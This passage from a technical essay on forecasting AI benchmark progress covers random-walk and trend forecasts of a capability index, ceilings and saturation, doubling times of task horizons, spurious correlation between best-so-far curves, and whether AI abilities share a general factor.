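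A short history also gives a poor estimate of K. With m past changes, this raises the squared error, measured against the estimated K, by an average factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and 1.12 for twenty. Farmer and Lafond therefore set their ranges using Student's t distribution, which has longer tails than the normal distribution.

A test of the method produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each made as if from an earlier date and using only the five most recent changes before it. The random walk was more accurate on average than a line fitted to the past, especially at short range. Its errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as expected in theory, after an adjustment for the tendency of similar surprises to follow one another.

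*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to this work, compared Farmer and Lafond's method with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows. Wright's law forecast only slightly better, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount. Adding a second input, such as computing power, to an AI forecast may not help much either, although neither study tested AI.

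The cost data for the 53 technologies support using a random walk when a series is too short for unit-root tests, as most of those series were. The analogy with best-so-far curves is imperfect because costs can rise as well as fall, while a best-so-far score can't get worse.

### The ECI one and three years ahead

A random-walk forecast of the quarterly ECI series adds four average quarterly gains of 3.30 points to the latest record of 162.48, giving 175.7 for June 2027. The six past quarterly changes have a standard deviation of 1.11, so the forecast's standard error is 1.11 × √(4 + 4²/6), or 2.9 points.

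If deviations from a fixed trend die out, the forecast comes from the least-squares line instead. Its standard error is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x(i) − x̄)²),

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line, n is the number of points, and x is the date of the forecast. The 1 allows for a new deviation, and the other two terms allow for errors in the line's height and slope. The forecasts, with one standard error either side, are:

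| Date | Random walk with drift | Fixed trend |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2026 | 165.8 ± 1.2 | 165.1 ± 1.3 |
| End of June 2027 | 175.7 ± 2.9 | 175.3 ± 1.7 |
| End of June 2029 | 202.1 ± 6.7 | 202.4 ± 3.1 |

The two methods give similar central forecasts, but the random walk has a wider uncertainty range. For June 2029, its 95% range is 185 to 219, compared with 194 to 210 for the fixed trend. The random walk's drift is estimated from only six quarterly changes, so uncertainty about the drift becomes the main source of error in forecasts more than a year and a half ahead.

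Both ranges are probably too narrow. The ECI's annual surprises, at about 2.2 points, are only 17% as large as its annual drift. For transistors, one of the steadier fast-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, the ratio was 48%. If the ECI were as erratic as transistors, the standard error for June 2027 would be about 8 points instead of 2.9. The range would also widen if surprises tended to be followed by others of the same sign. In Farmer and Lafond's extended formula, a moderate link between neighbouring quarters (θ = 0.5) raises the standard error from 2.9 to 3.6 points.

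A test on past data shows how misleading a short, calm period can be. At the end of September 2025, the series had only three changes, all between 2.0 and 2.9 points. A random walk fitted to those changes forecasts 157.3 for June 2026, with a 95% range that ends at 162.2. The actual score, 162.5, was just above that range and well above the fixed-trend range, which ended at 160.2. Both ranges were too narrow because the three gains used to estimate them were so similar.

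The newer forecasts did better in their first test. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, which is 1.2 points above the random-walk forecast for the end of that month and 1.9 points above the fixed-trend forecast. Both misses are within one and a half standard errors. The no-change forecast was 4.5 points too low.

This check is only approximate because the 167 comes from a later edition of the index, and scores can shift between editions by as much as the forecast errors. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as 161 and 160, but the September edition lists them as 162.5 and 161.7.

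Epoch AI publishes a forecast with the September data. To calculate a 90% prediction interval for the next record holder's score, it takes the 500 refitted lines used for its margin of error and adds the scatter of models around each one. The interval for 3 September 2026 runs from 162.0 to 170.8, which includes GPT-6 Astra's score. The interval for 1 January 2027 runs from 166.2 to 176.4, with a central value of 170.0.

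The January interval extends further above the central value than below it. A likely reason is o1-mini, the first point on the line. Its score could plausibly be 3.7 points lower but only 1.4 points higher, and a lower starting point makes the line steeper.

Epoch's interval includes errors in the benchmark scores but not the growing uncertainty of a random walk. The quarterly forecasts above largely ignore those errors. A forecast that included both sources of uncertainty would have a wider range than Epoch's interval or the quarterly forecasts.

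Until mid-September, the lower end of Epoch's interval was also below the existing record of 162.48. A model that scored there wouldn't have set a record, so the interval is a better forecast of a frontier model's score than of the curve's next value. A forecaster can correct this by simulating future scores and taking the running maximum in each simulation, starting from the current record.

Newer models have already been released. In *AI #195*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. The quarterly forecasts for the end of December 2026 are 169.1 ± 1.8 with a random walk and 168.5 ± 1.4 with a fixed trend. A best score much above 173 by then would be evidence that both forecasts underestimate the pace of progress or the uncertainty.

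Another problem with the 2029 forecasts is that measuring a score near 200 would require benchmarks that today's models mostly fail. The people who build those benchmarks will influence what the score means.

### Forecasting near a ceiling

A straight line fitted to rising percentage scores eventually passes 100%, so forecasts for a single benchmark need a ceiling. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer estimated the ceiling by fitting two kinds of S-shaped curve to the scores. The logistic curve rises fastest at half its ceiling, and the Gompertz curve rises fastest at about 37% of its ceiling.

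The table gives the shape he chose for each of five benchmarks. His criterion was the Akaike information criterion (AIC), on which lower is better:

| Benchmark | Points | Chosen shape | Estimated ceiling | AIC lead over a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | logistic | 94% | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | logistic | 92% | 12.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 2.3 |
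| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | straight line | none | |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | straight line | none | |

A ceiling of 104% is impossible because scores can't exceed 100%. Krakauer interprets it as a sign that HumanEval hadn't saturated, but it also shows that ten points determine a ceiling poorly. For MMLU, the logistic curve's lead of 1.1 is too small to be much evidence.

The AIC also favours complicated curves when there are very few points. The standard correction for small samples adds 20 to the AIC of a four-parameter curve fitted to seven points, but only 3 to that of a straight line. With this correction, the straight line is better by a wide margin for MMLU and by about 4 for HumanEval. The logistic curve is still better by about 2 for GPQA Diamond, but that lead disappears if the size of the noise is counted as a parameter, as it often is. The corrected AIC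 would then favour straight lines for all three benchmarks, even though straight lines can't remain accurate for long.

Forecasting with S-shaped curves is difficult because curves with different ceilings can look almost identical until they have risen a long way. Suppose scores follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and reach 11.9%, 18.2%, 26.9% and 37.8% in four successive years. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80% can give 11.8%, 18.4%, 27.1% and 37.5%, and no real benchmark is precise enough to distinguish the two. Five years after the last of these scores, the first curve reaches 88% and the second 74%.

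A running maximum makes it harder to estimate a benchmark's ceiling from a fitted S-curve, because a lucky record followed by a plateau looks like a curve levelling off. The fit may then place the ceiling close to the current record shortly before another model beats it.

Estimating the ceiling from the benchmark itself is safer than fitting it to the scores. If an audit finds that 8% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a forecaster can set the ceiling at about 92% and forecast the log-odds of the share of attainable points. When the error rate is uncertain, forecasts under two or three plausible ceilings show that uncertainty better than a forecast under a single fitted ceiling.

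Another option is to forecast the ECI and convert the result into a benchmark score, using the curve Epoch AI fitted for that benchmark. If the expected score is 50%, a standard error of 2.9 ECI points becomes a range of 35% to 65% on ARC-AGI and 44% to 56% on WeirdML, whose curve has a shallower slope.

If the expected score on ARC-AGI is 90%, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%. The uncertainty about the models' capability is unchanged, but it spans fewer percentage points because the curve flattens near its ceiling.

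## Comparing progress across tasks

Comparing the slopes of best-so-far curves is an unreliable way to tell whether AI is improving faster at one task, such as mathematics, than at another, such as driving. Two curves can have very different slopes even when the underlying systems improve at the same rate. They can also rise together when the two abilities are unrelated.

### How equal progress produces unequal curves

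Suppose typical systems improve by c = 0.1 units per period on each of two benchmarks, with Gumbel noise of scale 1. Developers make the same number of attempts every period on the first benchmark. On the second, the number of attempts grows tenfold over 20 periods, so its growth rate g is ln(10)/20, or 0.115 per period. A settled curve has a slope of c + g, so the first curve rises by 0.1 per period and the second by 0.215. Over 20 periods they gain 2.0 and 4.3 units. A reader would conclude that the second ability was advancing more than twice as fast, although typical systems improved at the same rate on both.

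The age of a benchmark can matter just as much, because a new curve has a start-up effect. The table gives the average rise per period, measured from period 1 to period 20 for the new benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attempts per period | Rise per period |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | constant | 0.100 |
| Settled | growing tenfold | 0.215 |
| New | constant | 0.216 |
| New | growing tenfold | 0.301 |

The true drift is 0.1 in every row. The best score on a new benchmark with a steady number of attempts rises about as fast as the best score on an old one where the number of attempts is growing rapidly, so readers can't distinguish the two cases by their slopes.

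More noise makes both effects larger. With a noise scale of 2 instead of 1, the settled curve with growing attempts would rise by 0.33 per period.

The same gain in capability can raise a benchmark score by different amounts, depending on the starting score and how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If a model's log-odds of success rise by 1, a score of 50% becomes 73%, but a score of 95% becomes only 98%. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores rise quickly once systems reach that level, but a wide range of difficulty makes the rise more gradual. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, going from 20% to 80% takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, where scores rise more slowly with capability.

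Ott and colleagues sorted curves into steady growth, early flattening, and a long flat stretch followed by a burst. A single S-shaped curve can look like any of the three, depending on whether the benchmark's results begin in the middle, near the top or near the bottom, which may explain some of the shapes they found. A late burst may mean that researchers made a breakthrough, or only that steadily improving systems reached the level needed to solve the benchmark's tasks.

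Their data describe an earlier period of AI, mostly in computer vision and language processing. Of the 3,765 benchmarks, only 1,935 had results from at least three different dates. The researchers sorted only curves with at least five records spread over a year or more, so a benchmark that two or three papers quickly solved couldn't appear among those that flattened early. The 1,079 curves came from just 654 benchmarks, because some have several measures.

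To compare such different tasks, Ott and colleagues divided each improvement by the benchmark's total improvement:

r(i) = (R(i) − R(i−1)) / (M − A),

where R(i) is the i-th record, A is the first result and M is the best. This puts error rates, accuracies and other measures in the same units. But it also makes a benchmark that went from 90% to 91% to 92% look identical to one that went from 10% to 50% to 90%. The researchers would have preferred a floor set by a trivially simple method and a ceiling set by experts, but most benchmarks had neither. Their formula can show when progress on a benchmark was concentrated. It can't show which benchmark saw more progress.

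### Ceilings and saturation

The general-knowledge benchmark MMLU illustrates how much a ceiling can distort a comparison. Scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for o1 in late 2024, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). The apparent slowdown depends on the scale and on the assumed ceiling:

| Interval | Points gained per year | Yearly growth in odds, ceiling 100% | Yearly growth in odds, ceiling 94% |
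|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 15 | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 3 | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

Measured in percentage points, progress fell to a fifth of its earlier rate. Most of the slowdown disappears if progress is measured against a maximum achievable score of 94%, which Krakauer estimated from seven data points. That estimate is weak, but the maximum is likely to be a little below 100% on a test whose answer key contains some errors.

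*From BERT to Frontier Agents* also fits a line to the odds of success on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, and finds that they grew by a factor of 5.8 a year between October 2024 and July 2026. This is weak evidence that AI improves more than twice as fast at programming as at general knowledge, because the periods barely overlap and the 14 programming scores mix developers' own results with independent ones. The latest scores are also 96% to 97%, where one percentage point changes the odds by about a third.

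According to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed on that benchmark had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the relevant code during training. Score gains near the top of such a benchmark may have little to do with programming ability.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its best models score close to its ceiling and their scores are too similar to tell apart. If the scores are similar but well below the ceiling, they call it stagnant. To measure this, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divide it by the gap's standard error to get R, and calculate

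S = exp(−R²).

S is 1 when the five leaders are tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The index treats each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model gets 94% on a 198-question test and the fifth-best gets 91%. S is 0.91 (very high) if the test is treated as having 14 questions, but 0.28 (low) if all 198 are counted. In the paper's own check, using the full number of questions left only 18% of benchmarks in the same category, and the rest must have moved to a less saturated one. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the index is better for ranking benchmarks than for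 counting how many have saturated.

S also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the highest observed score in place of the benchmark's ceiling. If five models tied at 30%, S would be 1.

One study's comparisons between types of benchmark are useful mainly as a warning that anyone who compares an old benchmark in one field with a new one in another is partly comparing their ages. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than English-only ones, but they were also newer, averaging 33 months old compared with 49 for the English-only ones. Of the benchmarks from the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

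Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking. This will probably make the problem worse, because more closely matched systems need longer or harder tests to tell them apart.

One possible remedy is to look at both how many tasks models solve and how they solve them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. Researchers chose tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions, and used its judgments to predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks.

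For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the baseline's. But the baseline was easy to beat because, like the no-change forecast, it allowed for no progress: it assumed that every new model would be as good as the average older one. The method was less dependable in earlier periods, when it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests on mathematics and science. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. New kinds of systems are the most likely to set records, so a method that underestimates them can't yet extend a best-so-far curve past its benchmark's ceiling.

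### Doubling times in different fields

Time horizons can replace percentage scores for comparing progress across tasks, because every task can be measured by how long it takes a human. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, fitting trends only to models that had set a new record. In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, horizons were doubling every two to six months. On a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics contest, they doubled about every three months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, although METR estimated it differently, using the time between failures.

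Others have since made similar estimates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8) for ten successive record holders, whose time horizons rise from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The human times are guesses by language models, because paying people to do the tasks would have cost too much. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds a doubling time of about 75 days, also from record holders, on mathematical problems that people solve by programming.

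AI performance can improve at similar rates on different tasks even when its levels are far apart. In METR's data, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming and reasoning, yet grew about as fast. METR describes computer use as roughly two years behind, which is consistent with that gap because horizons that double every four months grow 64-fold in two years. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary even more widely.

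These estimates have the same problems as the curves they are based on. Some public leaderboards lacked results for strong early models. METR thought the trend in one set of AIME results was probably too steep because models from early 2024 were missing, which made the curve start too low. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make overall AI progress look faster than it is.

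A less obvious problem is that a doubling time depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers rate more than 60,000 answers by language models to realistic written tasks from across the American labour market. A success was an answer that a manager would accept without edits. The researchers modelled the log-odds of success as

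α + δ·R + β·log₁₀(T),

where R is the model's release date and T is the time a person needs. The coefficient δ is the improvement from one month's models to the next, and β, which is negative, is the steepness.

For the success rate to stay the same when T doubles, the models have to gain 0.301 × |β| in log-odds, since log₁₀(2) is 0.301. The doubling time is therefore

0.301 × |β| / δ.

On the labour-market tasks, β was only −0.27, so success fell slowly as tasks got longer. The doubling time was 2.7 months, which implies that the log-odds of success rose by about 0.36 a year. Mertens and colleagues estimate a β of −1.08 on the tasks in METR's original study, where the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of almost 11 months.

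The comparison can also be made in the other direction:

| Tasks | Steepness β | Improvement in log-odds per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market, 2024 to 2025 | −0.27 | 0.36 | 2.7 months |
| METR's tasks, since 2024 | −1.08 | 1.3 | 2.9 months |

The second row combines METR's doubling time of 89 days with a steepness from its older set of tasks, so 1.3 is approximate. Even so, the doubling times are nearly equal, but the odds of success on a given task rose almost four times as fast on METR's tasks.

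The two measures can give opposite results for the same answers. When Mertens and colleagues raised the standard from acceptable work to work better than an average employee's, the doubling time fell from 2.7 months to 1.6, which looks like faster progress. But the time to halve the failure rate rose from 2.2–2.8 years to 3.2–4.5 years. They prefer to report changes in success rates because, on tasks where length hardly affects success, a tiny improvement can produce an extremely short doubling time.

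If doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by less than 0.25 for most models, METR considers the link between length and success too weak for a time horizon to mean much. It left out video questions under this rule because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. The labour-market tasks, at about 0.08 per doubling, would also fail this test. Where a benchmark published only overall scores, METR had to assume a value of 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, where the true value was much higher, this assumption made horizons appear to grow faster than they did.

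Steepness could therefore explain much of the difference between fields. Raising it from 0.08 to 0.6 per doubling would make the doubling time about seven times longer, even if success rates improved at the same speed. The doubling times for contest mathematics and driving differ by roughly that much.

### Why unrelated curves rise together

So far the danger has been seeing a difference that isn't there. It is even easier to see a connection that isn't there. Here are two invented best-so-far curves over ten periods. The first is the one from the list of ten scores, and the second belongs to an unrelated task:

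| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 41 | 41 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 61 |
| Second curve | 30 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The two curves never rise in the same period, but their correlation is 0.88. A standard test would give less than a one in a thousand chance of a correlation this high if the curves were unconnected. The correlation between their period-to-period changes is −0.41.

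Two best-so-far curves over the same dates can't be negatively correlated, because neither curve ever falls. A correlation can be negative only if one series rises while the other falls between some pair of dates. If each curve rises at least once, the correlation is positive, whatever the curves measure.

Statisticians call this spurious correlation. A standard reference in economics is Clive Granger and Paul Newbold's 1974 paper on regressions between unrelated random walks. The usual test fails because it treats each period as independent evidence, but when a series has a unit root or a trend, each period adds little new information. More data doesn't help. If two unrelated benchmarks each have a drift of 0.1 per period and independent Gumbel noise, their raw scores have a correlation of about 0.2 over 20 periods and 0.8 over 100.

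### One general ability or many

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* examines the claim that AI systems have a single general capability that drives their scores on every test. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of scores that captures the most variation between models. When psychologists apply the same method to people's test results, this average typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation. For 19 AI models on five benchmarks, it explained 90%.

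Early models do badly on everything and later ones do well on everything, so a comparison across eras would show a strong common factor even if the abilities had improved for separate reasons. It would be wrong to infer from this that AI is more general than people are, because human subjects are not successive versions, each built to improve on the last. Krakauer points this out himself and tries two ways around the problem.

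The first is to remove each benchmark's average rise over time and analyse what remains. The first factor's share then falls from 90% to 77%. The second is to look only at models from the same period. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, where the share for all 22 models together is 93%, the results are:

| Period | Models | Share explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
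| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Models that beat their contemporaries on one benchmark tend to beat them on others, which is the best reply to the charge of spurious correlation. Among the seven models from mid-2024, a single common factor explained 77% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks. When Krakauer randomly shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, about one shuffle in 10,000 produced a factor that strong.

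The decline from 92% to 64% is much weaker evidence. With seven models and four benchmarks, randomly shuffled scores give a first factor that explains at least 64% of the variance one time in twenty, and with only four models this would happen more often. Krakauer accepts that nobody can test the last period statistically. He is more confident about the earlier drop, but his evidence for it comes from seven or eight models per period. The average correlation between two benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.73, and for a single pair of benchmarks a change of that size is less than one standard error.

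Comparing models from different eras makes abilities look more unified than they are, but comparing models from a short period can have the opposite effect, because they may differ less in general ability. This lowers the correlations between benchmarks even if nothing about AI has changed. Suppose general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each benchmark adds its own independent variation of 1 point. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.90, and the first factor on five benchmarks explains 92% of the variance. If general ability varies by only 1.5 points, the correlation falls to 0.69 and the share to 75%. Krakauer found a similar drop on five benchmarks, from 92% to 77%, and attributes it to laboratories specialising. But his second period lasted about six months, compared with 13 for the first, and average scores rose from 59% to 80%, closer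 to the ceiling, so scores may simply have varied less between models.

A larger study reached a similar result with more caution. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 combinations of model and effort setting, all tested on the same twelve benchmarks by one organisation, and set the thresholds before the analysis. Scores on the first, general factor closely followed release dates. Removing the effect of release date lowered this factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so even with 96 combinations, it is not possible to estimate reliably how much of the general factor is a time trend. Many combinations are the same model at different effort settings, and with one combination per model the estimated drop was 24 points.

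Zhu also tried predicting scores on four benchmarks of paid professional work from the other benchmarks. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. Some of that success comes from newer models being better at everything, since release timing and model size alone accounted for 46%. Removing the time trend would help, but it would also remove some real progress. Zhu recommends that buyers choosing between current models compare those released at about the same time.

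### A procedure for comparing two tasks

The best starting point for comparing progress on two benchmarks is a list of models tested on both in the same way. Both curves then include the same attempts on the same dates, so neither can look steeper just because its leaderboard omitted a strong early model. Growth in the number of attempts can still raise the noisier benchmark's curve more, but the difference will usually be smaller than with separate lists.

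If the two benchmarks' lists of models have to differ, the analyst can draw the same number of attempts at random from each benchmark in each quarter, build the two curves, and repeat this many times. Averaging each benchmark's slopes removes the effect of a growing number of attempts, and the spread of the slopes shows how much the result depends on a few models. The comparison should cover the same calendar period for both tasks and leave out any start-up phase.

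Because benchmark scores have a maximum, the comparison needs a cutoff rule chosen in advance, such as ending it when either benchmark's best score reaches 90% of the attainable maximum. Both curves have to stop on that date. Deleting only the scores above the limit would leave the weaker models' scores in place, so progress would appear to stall even though the best systems had passed the limit.

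Testing whether two abilities improve together requires correlating the changes in their curves, not the levels. Monthly changes on a best-so-far curve are mostly zero, and the same advance can show up on two benchmarks a few weeks apart. Quarterly or half-yearly changes are therefore better, though there will be few of them. With enough models, it is more informative to compare those released within the same few months and see whether the ones that do unusually well on one task also do well on the other, although a narrow range of ability lowers the correlation.

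Claiming that one field is advancing faster than another also requires a common scale. An index such as the ECI can provide one only if a single underlying ability largely determines scores on both benchmarks. The analyst can check this by looking for models that do much better on one benchmark than the index predicts. Time horizons can provide a common scale only if success rates clearly fall as tasks get longer, and the analyst has to measure how steeply they fall in each field separately. If either check fails, the analyst can still report how much the success rate rose on a fixed set of tasks in each field over the same months, without claiming that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress in both.
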